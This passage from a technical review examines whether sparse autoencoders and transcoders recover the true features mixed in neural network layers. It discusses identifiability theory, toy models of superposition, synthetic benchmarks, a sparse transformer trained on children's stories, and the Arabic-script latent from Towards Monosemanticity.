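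The theorem used in the first step assumes that the layer has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. Under this assumption, the features do not outnumber the units, so there are no missing dimensions for compressed sensing to make up for. If the features do outnumber the units, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the theorem no longer guarantees that the responses are linear. The theorem also assumes that the variables lie on a sphere and are usually all non-zero, whereas compressed sensing needs sparse variables. The argument therefore does not connect its first two steps, although each may hold approximately in real networks.

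The last step has weaknesses too. In "apple, orange, android", the odd one out is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems, so the score depends on the context people assume. An interpretability test would also count a feature as a failure if the network uses it but nobody understands it.

### Shrinking and vanishing features

Even when the equation h = Wf is exactly right, an SAE may return the wrong values. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper published at the ICLR 2026 conference, analyse a simplified SAE with no biases and no L1 penalty, whose encoder and decoder share the same weights. The features are independent of one another, and overlapping directions form regular shapes, such as opposite pairs or triangles. For this case they give a closed-form solution, in which each latent reads along its feature's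 own direction and applies a ReLU:

latents = ReLU(WᵀWf)

Two of their examples show what can go wrong:

| Arrangement | True values | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 has its own unit; features 2 and 3 have opposite directions on another unit | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| Three directions at 120 degrees in two units | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

In the example with opposite directions, the strongest feature shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2, and the weakest appears to be the strongest. The decoder still rebuilds the units' responses, 0.5 and 0.2, exactly. The layer stores only the difference between features 2 and 3, so no decoder could recover their true values. The information here is already missing from the responses, whereas Cui and colleagues attribute the loss to the SAE.

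In the 120-degree example, the encoder is partly responsible. Equal amounts of the three features still cancel out, but a decoder that assumes at least one feature is absent would return (0.4, 0.2, 0), whereas the SAE misses feature 2 completely and leaves a reconstruction error.

The closed-form solution is not always the best one, contrary to the theorem. Suppose each of the three features at 120 degrees is 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. The formula gives a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.094. Multiplying all the SAE's weights by 1.095 reduces it to 0.075, because the formula halves the values whenever two features are active. The proof shows only that the reconstruction errors average to zero, which doesn't minimize the mean squared error. The rescaled SAE still shrinks each feature in an active pair from 1 to 0.55, so the main conclusion still holds in this example.

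Cui and colleagues also prove that the formula is optimal and recovers every feature when features are so rare that two almost never appear together, provided no two feature directions have a positive dot product. They add that under these conditions the solution is unique if the SAE has exactly one latent per feature. A layer with four features pointing right, left, up and down in a plane is a counterexample. Four latents along the diagonals can reconstruct each feature perfectly by activating two latents at 0.71 each, but no latent matches a feature. In the published proof, Cui and colleagues work through only two perpendicular features before asserting the general result. Their analysis leaves out an L1 penalty, which would favour the correct latents here because their activations total 1 instead of 1.41.

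The proposed remedy starts from the difference between two errors. If e_i is the error in feature i, and all directions have length 1, the formula's solution satisfies

reconstruction error = feature error + sum over pairs i ≠ j of e_i × e_j × (w_i · w_j)

Errors in features with opposing directions cancel in the reconstruction. In the example with opposite directions, features 2 and 3 are each off by 0.8, which gives a feature error of 1.28, but the pair term is −1.28, so the reconstruction error is zero. Cui and colleagues therefore weight each unit's contribution to the loss, with smaller weights for units that mix more features. Since nobody knows the mixing in a real network, they use the variance of the responses as a rough guide to it.

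On the language model Pythia-160M, descriptions of the reweighted SAEs' latents predicted the latents' activity better, by an average of 3.8 percentage points over 12 layers. This is evidence that the latents were more interpretable, but it doesn't show that the SAEs recovered the correct values. No weighting could recover the opposite features in the example.

### Matching how often latents and features are active

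An SAE can also fail because its latents are active too often or too rarely during training. In experiments with artificial data, Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) observed that a latent learns a single feature reliably when the two are active about equally often, which they call "neuron resonance". A latent that is active on too many inputs picks up other features, while one that is hardly ever active gets almost no training signal.

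The match doesn't need to be exact. If a feature is active on a fraction p of inputs and the layer has m units, the theory says that a latent can learn it when the latent's own frequency q lies roughly in the range

p < q < the smaller of √p and m × p

up to logarithmic factors. For a feature active on one input in 10,000, the range is 0.01% to 1% in a layer of 1,000 units, but only 0.01% to 0.2% in a layer of 20 units. More superposition therefore leaves less room for error. Chen and colleagues put the change between the two regimes at about m = √d, where d is again the number of features.

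In practice, nobody knows the features' frequencies in advance. The training method Group Bias Adaptation therefore divides the latents into groups, ten by default, with target activation frequencies from 10% down to 0.01%. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error but does not change the biases. About every 50 steps, the method counts how often each latent was active. It lowers the bias of any latent that was active more often than its target, and raises the bias of any latent that was almost never active. The method has no L1 penalty to tune, and it reserves latents for rare features.

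Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this method recovers every feature after a fixed number of training steps, meaning that each has at least one latent pointing in almost the same direction. Besides the four conditions for identifiability, the proof assumes that the feature directions are random, that all features are about equally common, and that each is strong on enough of the inputs that contain it. The simplified method has one group and a fixed bias, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover the method they recommend for real networks.

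The proof also needs a very wide SAE, with roughly

d × (1/q)^(1/s²)

latents, where s is a feature's strength on an input scaled to a total length of 1. If three equally strong features are active at once, s² is 1/3. With q = 1%, this comes to a million latents per feature. In their simulations, Chen and colleagues needed at most three. They explain the gap by an assumption that makes the mathematics manageable, that each latent learns independently of the others. In a real SAE, once a latent represents a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, and the other latents have less reason to learn it. The guarantee is thus pessimistic about width, but it is optimistic about the data. In the simulations, recovery fell sharply once features occurred together about as often as the 1/√d limit allows.

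### Assumptions that a real network may break

All of these methods assume that a feature has a single direction. The orientation of an object is a simple counterexample, because it returns to its starting point after a full turn. Suppose a layer stores an angle as

unit 1 = cos(angle)

unit 2 = sin(angle)

Four latents that point right, up, left and down can reconstruct every angle perfectly, with at most two active at a time, and so can the same four latents rotated by any amount. If all angles are equally common, the average L1 penalty is also the same for every rotation, so nothing in the data distinguishes one dictionary from another, and repeated training runs may learn different ones. More latents would lower the penalty, because the values for one angle can add up to as much as 1.41 with four latents but need never exceed 1.04 with twelve. The SAE can therefore split one angle into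 many narrow latents, each of which looks like a separate feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues list newer methods that look for planes or curved surfaces instead of single directions. Klindt and colleagues point to extensions of compressed sensing that may make recovery possible in such cases.

The methods also assume that features combine by addition. If a layer produces an extra pattern only when a cat and a car appear together, no sum of the cat and car directions can reproduce it. An SAE has to leave the pattern in its reconstruction error or give the combination its own latent. In language models, attention layers combine information from several words, with weights that depend on the words. Cui and colleagues argue that their results still apply because attention mostly selects one word, but this is a poor approximation when attention is spread over many words.

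Finally, features in real data are not independent. If two features always have the same value, no method can recover more than the sum of their directions from the responses. Partial dependence is more common, for example between general and specific features. Cui and colleagues suggest that an SAE finds "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" more easily than "blue", because the specific features are rarer and don't overlap. An SAE that learned these three features instead would have no latent for "blue", but a probe could still detect it by adding the three latents.

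## Experiments in which the mixed features are known

An SAE can reconstruct a layer well with the wrong features, and nobody knows the right features of an ordinary network to compare them with. Some researchers have therefore built systems whose features they chose themselves, or whose parts they can at least look up. These systems range in realism from lists of random numbers to a small language model trained on children's stories.

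### Small networks trained on artificial features

The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* store a list of n feature values in m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct the list. Each value is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. If x is the list, the network computes

h = Wx

reconstruction = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W again holds the feature directions, and b is a list of biases. Training adjusts W and b to reduce a squared error that weights some features more than others.

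Without the ReLU, the network always stored the m most important features at right angles and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, the result depended on sparsity. For five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found three arrangements:

| How often each feature is zero | What the network stored |
|---|---|
| never | the two most important features, at right angles |
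| 80% of inputs | the four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% of inputs | all five features, as a pentagon |

The ReLU removes negative interference, so two features with opposite directions cause no error unless both are active at once. If five features have directions of length 1 arranged in a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 removes that error, but it also lowers the correct values unless the directions are made longer.

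Elhage and colleagues also found that the switch from dropping a feature to sharing space with it is abrupt. They trained networks with two features and a single unit, and varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. A short calculation shows roughly where the switch should occur. Let each feature be active with probability p, independently of the other, and let the second have importance I, compared with 1 for the first, where I is at most 1. If the unit stores only the first feature, the best guess for the second is its average, and the loss is

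I × (p/3 − p²/4)

If the unit stores f1 − f2, errors occur only when both features are active. Each estimate is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6, so the loss is

(1 + I) × p²/6

Sharing is better if p is below 4I / (2 + 5I). This threshold is 0.57 if the two features are equally important and 0.16 if the second is a tenth as important as the first. The two arrangements have equal loss at the threshold, but the second feature's direction has length 0 in one and 1 in the other, so a tiny change in p can abruptly change that length in the better of the two arrangements. The calculation compares only these two fixed arrangements, whereas a trained network can also use intermediate lengths.

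Insufficient training can look like superposition. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the experiments with 20 features and 20 units, enough for each feature to have its own dimension. With each feature zero on 99% of inputs, about 82% of the features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly.

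These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition. They are weaker evidence of how common it is, because the task rewarded the network for storing every feature and the features were independent. They also don't test whether a researcher could find the feature directions without being told them, because anyone can read the directions from the columns of W.

### Two words merged into one

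In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2018) made a known mixture out of real text. They studied word embeddings calculated from the words that appear near each word. "Tie" has a single embedding, although it can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, and nobody knows what embeddings the separate meanings would have.

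They therefore picked two random words, which are unlikely to be related, and treated them as one artificial word. Its embedding turned out to be close to a weighted sum of the embeddings of the original words:

merged word ≈ α × word 1 + β × word 2

This suggests that the embedding of a real ambiguous word is also a weighted sum, with one term for each meaning. The terms cannot be worked out from the sum alone, because infinitely many pairs of lists add up to the same total. Sparse coding can also use the embeddings of the other words in the vocabulary. If one direction helps to reconstruct "tie", "scarf" and "shirt", and another helps to reconstruct "tie", "draw" and "match", the two directions are good candidates for two meanings of "tie". Arora, Li and colleagues report that sparse coding approximately recovers the meanings in this way.

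The known answer covers only the merging of unrelated words. The meanings of a real word are often related, like the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river, and the experiment doesn't show how related meanings combine. An embedding also summarises every use of a word in the training text, so it resembles an averaged response more than a layer's response to one sentence. A language model processing "he loosened his tie" can use the other words to help separate the meanings of "tie".

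### Random directions and four SAE designs

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested current SAE designs on synthetic activity. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features. Each input was the sum of about 20 of these on average, each scaled by a random strength around 1. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct target for how many should be active at a time (20), which nobody would know for a real network.

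To score an SAE, they compared each true direction with its closest latent and counted a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. They ran the test twice, once with equally common features and once with features whose frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs down to one input in 300,000.

| | TopK | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies | 99.9% of features recovered | almost none; 3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK |
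| Unequal frequencies | 43% | 7–9% |

The three designs that failed in the first test still had an explained variance of about 0.67. In the second test, all four reached 0.71, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others.

Explained variance is a poor guide here, partly because the space contains so many directions. The closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given response pattern, so subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the pattern's squared length. Twenty such steps, each applied to what remains, would remove roughly 90%, even if none of the directions belonged to a real feature. The SAEs in this test choose their latents in a single linear step, so they cannot use the dictionary this efficiently, but many sets of wrong directions would still let them reconstruct the responses fairly well.

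The crowding also makes it hard to tell which features are active. If every active feature has strength 1, the interference in the readout of an inactive feature has a standard deviation of √(20/100) = 0.45. About 40 of the roughly 3,180 inactive features would then look at least as strong as an active one. Compressed sensing theory doesn't guarantee recovery either, because the layer has only 100 dimensions and the guarantees require k log(d/k), which is about 101, times a constant that is usually well above 1.

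Even so, TopK found almost every direction when the features were equally common. The responses therefore contained enough information to identify the directions, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other three designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves fewer alternative dictionaries for training to find. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. TopK always used 20 features, while the true number active varied between inputs, typically from about 15 to 25, so its advantage did not come from describing the data more accurately.

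The low scores in the second test look less severe when features are weighted by how often they occur, because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that finds only common features is still useful for describing typical inputs, but it is of little use for finding a rare feature, such as one linked to an unusual kind of failure.

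### Features that depend on one another

Features in this test were independent, but real ones form hierarchies and tend to occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adds both properties to a larger artificial dataset. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Hierarchies, 128 in all, contain 10,880 of the features. For example, a "golden retriever" feature could be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" could not be active together because they are alternatives under "animal". Random correlations link features across the whole set.

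They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because they expect SAEs for language models to have far fewer latents than features too. They then matched each latent with the closest true feature and measured how well the latent's activity predicted that feature. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so a linear decoder could read those features very well.

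Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the best threshold for each probe, but counted a latent as active whenever its value was above zero. A latent that responds weakly to related features would lose precision under that rule, even if a higher threshold could exclude those weak responses. In addition, one average is taken over latents, several of which may match the same feature, while the other is taken over features.

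The comparison between SAE designs is cleaner, and it again shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without recovering the true features. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite poor explained variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, had the highest explained variance but recovered the features poorly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then represented the same features in fewer dimensions. The explained variance fell for most designs, as expected from the added interference, but it rose for matching pursuit even though the match to the true features got worse. The calculation used for the 100-dimensional test shows why this can happen. With 4,096 random directions and 25 steps, matching pursuit would explain roughly 20% of the variance in 1,536 dimensions, but about 75% in 256 dimensions. A more powerful encoder can therefore improve the reconstruction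 by using accidental overlaps, without learning anything about the features.

Strengthening the correlations between features had a similar but smaller effect. It raised the explained variance of most designs and slightly lowered F1, which fits earlier evidence that SAEs merge features that often occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are at fault, since the data follow the linear representation hypothesis exactly. However, their SAEs were too small to give every feature a latent, and a small SAE can reduce its squared error by mixing several features in one latent. Three of the four designs still failed in the 100-dimensional test, where the SAEs had exactly the right size, but that test was also much more crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions instead of 34 in 768. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the design from both size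 and crowding. They also don't show whether TopK's advantage would hold with hierarchy and correlation, because the benchmark's published comparison includes BatchTopK but not plain TopK.

### Finding a direction and steering by it

All of these scores compare directions or activity, and none of them changes a feature to see what happens. Bal did this in July 2026 with a toy network like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network had 32 features and 8 units, stored 22 features well and dropped the 10 least important ones. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8 units and matched each stored feature with the latent whose direction had the highest cosine, ignoring its sign. A cosine of 0.9 counted as recovery. Each match then went through three tests:

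1. On inputs that contain only this feature, is the latent ever active?
2. If the latent is set to zero on those inputs, how much does the feature's value in the network's output fall, compared with the average change in the other features?
3. On inputs without the feature, how much does its output value rise if the latent is set to a fixed value?

The third test is steering. In an SAE with four active latents per input, all 22 features passed the cosine threshold. Two of the matched latents were never active when their feature was present, although their cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998.

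Features with opposite directions explain both cases. The cosine between features 1 and 8, for example, was −0.9998, and the same latent was the closest match for both. The latent was active whenever feature 1 was present. Feature 8 gave it a negative input, which the activation rule turned into zero. Setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing, so the second test found no effect. But when Bal set the latent to a negative value, feature 8's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other features. The latent's direction can therefore be used to steer feature 8, even though its activity can't be used to detect it.

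Much of this result depends on ignoring the cosine's sign. The SAE could never produce the negative value that Bal used for steering. With 128 latents for 22 features, it also had room for another latent pointing the opposite way, which would be active for feature 8. Accepting only positive cosines would identify such a latent if it existed. The experiment is still a good reason to be cautious about unsigned cosines, which many recovery scores use.

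The summary of Bal's paper says that in a worse SAE, with 13 active latents, up to 77% of the features that passed the cosine bar had a latent that never responded to them. But the 77% is 17 of all 22 matches, and only one of those 17 had passed the bar. In a second run with stricter control over the order of calculations, 18 of the 22 features passed, and 3 of those 18 (17%) had an inactive latent. The share of features that passed the bar rose from about 11% in the first run to 82% in the second, so the results for this SAE depend heavily on details of the training run.

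Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using directions estimated from short sets of prompts about 83 topics. Only 7 topics reached a cosine of 0.5, and one of those 7 had a latent that was never active. Seven topics are too few for a meaningful rate, and the true directions are unknown.

### A language model with specialised units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) came closer to a real network by training a language model whose own units could serve as the known features for checking what a method recovers. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The model has five layers, which pass 256 numbers per word to one another. For each word, the feed-forward part of each layer keeps the 8 largest responses among its 8,192 units and sets the rest to zero.

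Each unit has a list of input weights, called its key, and a direction that it adds to the layer's output, called its value vector. The output is

output = sum over the 8 active units of (unit's response × unit's value vector)

This is the kind of sparse sum that SAEs assume. The directions and the number of active units are known, and the responses are never negative. The equation doesn't guarantee that each unit stands for a single feature, so Korznikov and colleagues tested this separately.

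GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each unit based on the texts that most strongly activated it, then used the description to sort 20 new excerpts by whether they activated the unit. Half of them did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Averaged over 100 random units from the sparse model, GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 66.7% for an ordinary model with as many units as the sparse one, so the gain came from the sparsity and not from the extra units.

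The test favours strong responses because it samples active excerpts in proportion to response strength. Weaker responses can be less specific. One unit in the fourth layer responds most strongly to a dash or colon that introduces a surprise, as in "she saw something strange – a broken wheel". At half its peak response, it responds to the word "a" in such sentences. At a tenth of its peak, its examples include "that" in "she heard that her older brother" and "It" in "It was foolish". So although the units are known parts of the model, calling each one a feature is an approximation.

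There is also evidence that the model uses them. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only 11 of the feed-forward units active preserved about 95% of that probability, and removing only those 11 reduced it to a fifth of its original value. For 15 of 16 such prompts, 50 units or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the probability, with a median of 12. Removing these units did not always have much effect, however. For a sentence that ends in "mirror", three units were enough to produce the word, but removing them left 90% of its probability, so other units must support the same prediction.

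Specialisation does not seem to reduce accuracy much at this scale. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from 35 models with different numbers of units that a model with 8 active units instead of 64 needs about 2.3 times as many units in total to keep the same prediction error.

### Comparing SAEs and transcoders with the known units

The first use of this model was to check whether SAEs or transcoders find its value vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained both on the middle layer, with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time. The SAE had to reconstruct the layer's output, which the transcoder had to predict from the layer's input. For each known value vector, they found the latent with the most similar output direction and averaged these cosines:

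score = average over value vectors of (highest cosine with any latent)

They repeated the comparison with other sparsity levels and designs:

| Setting | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active on average | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder also had a smaller error in predicting the layer's output, at 0.01 of the output's variation compared with 0.038 for the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the transcoder benefits because it isn't given the output it has to produce, although this seems to make its task harder. An SAE can lower its error with any convenient set of directions, whereas a transcoder also has to determine from the input when each direction applies.

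An average cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give. With 8,192 random latents in 256 dimensions, the closest one to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.24. If each value vector were matched either perfectly or only as well as chance, the transcoder's score of 0.709 would mean that it had found about 62% of them, and the SAE's 0.465 that it had found about 30%. But the averages could be the same if every vector had a mediocre match and none had a good one. Chance could also be higher than 0.24, because the directions in a trained model are not spread evenly. The ranking is convincing, but we can't tell from the scores how many units either method identified.

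The comparison also suits transcoders unusually well. Each of the model's feed-forward layers forms weighted sums of its input, keeps the 8 largest and adds up the matching output directions. A TopK transcoder does the same, so with the right weights it would be an exact copy of the layer. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the advantage remains when the transcoder keeps 4 or 16 latents or uses another design. This only partly addresses the problem, since all of those transcoders still have the same basic form as the layer. They would not benefit in this way if the model used ordinary dense layers.

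The SAE's failure is harder to explain, because the correct dictionary was available to it, with the right size and the right number of active entries. Its score still stayed between 0.365 and 0.469 in every setting.

### Turning specialised units into mixed ones

The second study in *Sparse Transformer* started with specialised units and compressed them into mixed ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained a smaller layer to imitate the same middle layer, using 50,000 training steps on pairs of the original layer's inputs and outputs. The smaller layer has 1,024 units, an eighth as many as the original, and no limit on how many can be active. Its remaining error was 0.078 of the output's variation, so it is a good but imperfect copy.

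To see where each original unit ended up, they calculated how its "mass" is distributed over the dense units:

1. Collect all the inputs on which the original unit is active.
2. Average the response of every dense unit over those inputs.
3. Divide each average by the total of all 1,024 averages, so that the shares add up to 1.
4. Rank the dense units by their share and count how many are needed to reach 80%.

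If there were only five dense units, with average responses of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, their shares of the total would be 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, so three units would make up 80%. In the real layer, it took about 20 dense units to make up 80%.

The paper also measures which original units each dense unit draws on, but says only that these shares are "defined analogously". This presumably means collecting the inputs on which the dense unit is active, averaging each original unit's response over them, and dividing by the total. On this measure, each dense unit drew 80% of its mass from about 150 original units. Korznikov and colleagues see the contrast between 20 and 150 as the signature of superposition, and note that 20 × 8 is close to 150.

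A measure built on conditional averages can greatly overstate the mixing, because it counts everything that is active at the same time. For example, whenever a dense unit that perfectly copies one original unit is active, that original unit is active, but so are seven others. If all eight respond equally strongly, the copied unit gets only 12.5% of the mass, and the rest goes to whatever else was active. If the other seven varied evenly over the whole layer, it would take more than 6,000 original units to reach 80%, although the dense unit has exactly one meaning. Real units differ widely in how often they are active, which would make the number smaller, but it would still be far above one. The other possible reading of the definition, which averages the dense unit's response over the inputs that activate each original unit, gives the same 12.5% in this example.

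Another result in the paper suggests that such background activity is substantial. Korznikov and colleagues compared how pairs of original units are distributed over the dense units, using the total variation distance, which is 1 minus the mass that two distributions share. The average distance was 0.29 for units that often occur together and 0.44 for units that rarely do. They conclude that features that occur together end up in the same dense units. But even the units that rarely occur together share 56% of their mass on average. If each original unit used its own random set of 20 dense units out of 1,024, the overlap would be about 2%. The most likely explanation is that some dense units respond strongly to almost everything, and so make up a large share of every average.

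Subtracting each dense unit's overall average response would remove most of this background, but not the effect of features that occur together. For example, in stories that begin "Once upon a time", a dense unit that responds to only one original unit would also seem to respond to every other original unit typically active at the same word.

The measure can also undercount the original units that influence a dense unit. It misses those that make the dense unit respond less, because an average of non-negative responses cannot reflect a negative influence. On the natural reading, it also gives little mass to an original unit that is rarely active, however strongly the dense unit responds to it. Stopping at 80% leaves out many of these rarely active units.

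Korznikov and colleagues included a random baseline, which shows that chance would not produce the trained layer's distributions. But it doesn't show how a dense unit with one meaning would score. A simple check would be to apply the same calculation to the original units. If the average original unit also drew 80% of its "mass" from about 150 units of its own layer, the figure for the dense units would not be evidence of mixing.

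The weights provide separate evidence, because the shares were calculated only from responses. For each dense unit, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weights of the original units in proportion to their shares:

predicted weights = sum over original units of (share × original unit's weights)

They did this for both the input and output weights. The cosine between the predicted and actual weights was typically about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling, so the dense units' weights are related to those of the original units that are active with them. But a cosine of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the weights, and the result does not confirm that 150 original units contribute. A dense unit that copied a single original unit could also produce a high cosine. Suppose the copied unit had 12.5% of the mass and the rest were spread evenly over 150 others with unrelated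 weights. The contributions of those others would mostly cancel, and the cosine would still be about 0.87.

There are better reasons to believe that the dense units are mixed. If 1,024 dense units represent all 8,192 original ones, each must represent at least eight on average, although the copy may have dropped some rare units without much increase in error. The paper's example, dense unit 310, also looks like a mixture. The four original units that influence it most respond to the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon". Different words cannot occupy the same position in a text, so simultaneous activity is unlikely to explain why all four are linked to this dense unit. However, this is one chosen example, and the typical number of features per dense unit could be far below 150.

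The compressed layer also differs from the dense layers of ordinary language models because it learned to copy a sparse layer. An ordinary layer learns to predict text and may not approximate any sparse layer. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a five-layer model of children's stories has mostly simple features, such as characters' moods and common phrases. Still, the compressed layer would allow a harder test of SAEs and transcoders than the one they ran. Both methods could be trained on its 1,024 mixed units and scored against the 8,192 original ones. The transcoder would then lose the advantage of imitating a layer built like itself.

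## Sparse autoencoders on trained language models

Researchers who train an SAE on an ordinary language model have no known features to check it against, so they judge its latents indirectly. They look at which text activates a latent, how changing the latent affects the model's output, and whether latents do better than simpler methods on a practical task.

### A model with one layer

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) carried out the most detailed early study, *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained a small one-layer language model, recorded the responses of its 512 feed-forward units to 8 billion tokens of text, and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on those responses. Most of their analysis concerns one SAE with 4,096 latents, or eight per unit. The units themselves responded to mixtures of very different kinds of text. One, for example, responded to academic citations,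 English dialogue, requests sent to web servers and Korean text.

They had first tried to avoid the problem by training models with very sparse units. Even when only one unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, some units were still polysemantic. A small example explains why. Suppose a model has a single unit that is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. A language model's loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct word). If the unit responds to only one situation, the model is certain there and has to guess among three words elsewhere:

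loss = ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the unit responds to two of the situations, the model always has to choose between two words:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the mixed unit. Sparsity can still help, since the sparse model trained on children's stories had much more specialised units than an ordinary model.

Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE over more powerful sparse coding algorithms because those algorithms might extract features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder has about the same form as one of the network's own layers, so the network could plausibly access whatever the encoder finds. However, an SAE can miss features that a more powerful algorithm would recover.

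### The latent for Arabic script

One of the 4,096 latents responds to text in Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5.

The latent doesn't respond to all Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive for five cases of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different latent was active in exactly those cases. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and this latent typically responds only to the second, while another responds to the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's value and a computed score for Arabic script was 0.74. So "Arabic script" is spread over several latents, of which this is the main one.

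Researchers next checked how the latent affects the model's output. This evidence is partly independent, because the SAE learned only from the units' responses, not from how the model uses them. In a one-layer model, researchers can follow a latent's direction through the output weights and calculate roughly how it changes the probability of each possible next token. This latent has little effect on most tokens, but it makes a small, separate group of Arabic characters and parts of characters more likely.

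Bricken and colleagues then set the latent to zero while the model read Arabic text. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and in one example its prediction of a full stop got better. They also fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued the list "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10". In tests of this kind, the generated text matched what the latent appeared to represent.

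A researcher who examined the 512 units one at a time would almost certainly have missed this feature. When Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 strongest examples for every unit, they found Arabic script in only one example. Unit 489, whose responses correlate best with the latent, responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for a small fraction of its activity. It is also the best match for a latent that responds to Hebrew, with a correlation of only 0.1. Few texts are in two languages at once, so languages can share a unit with little interference, as cars and dogs do in InceptionV1.

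The latent's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 units, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. In a second model trained from a different random start, an SAE produced a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's.

This is good evidence that Arabic script is readable from the layer and that the model uses the latent's direction, but weaker evidence that the SAE has identified that direction exactly. Bricken and colleagues point out that if a latent's direction were slightly off, its weak responses would be inconsistent, and this latent responds weakly mostly to text that isn't in Arabic script.

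### Rating latents against units

Bricken and colleagues chose the latents for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) because a program can easily recognise such text. To find out how typical these latents are, a co-author rated a sample of latents and units without knowing which were which. A unit can seem to respond to a single feature if one examines only its strongest responses, so he rated examples from eleven equal ranges between zero and the maximum. His scores reflected how specific his explanation was, how well the examples fitted it, and whether it also accounted for the effect on the model's output.

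He rated 412 ranges from 162 latents and units. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for units, where 0 meant that he could not think of a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. Ranges with stronger responses fitted the explanations better than those with weaker responses.

The gap is too large to be due to sampling chance, but there was only one rater, who had worked on the project and may sometimes have been able to guess whether he was rating a latent or a unit. The analysis also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents because they were never or almost never active. An automated test gave a smaller difference. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote a description of each latent or unit and used the description to judge which tokens the latent or unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for units, where guessing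 would give 50%.

None of this shows how much of the layer the latents cover. One measure of coverage replaces the layer's responses with the SAE's reconstruction:

share recovered = (loss without the layer − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss without the layer − original loss)

The share was 79% for the SAE with 4,096 latents and 94.5% for one with 131,072. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading this as the share of the layer that they understand, because some latents have no clear meaning and the 21% missing from the smaller SAE may depend on a very large number of rare features.

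*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports similar results from independent work. One of its latents responds only to apostrophes, though not all of them. Two others respond to apostrophes in different contexts, such as those in "they'll" and "don't". In one of the larger SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The activating text isn't enough to determine whether these are a hundred features or one feature split into a hundred pieces.

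### Larger models and newer uses

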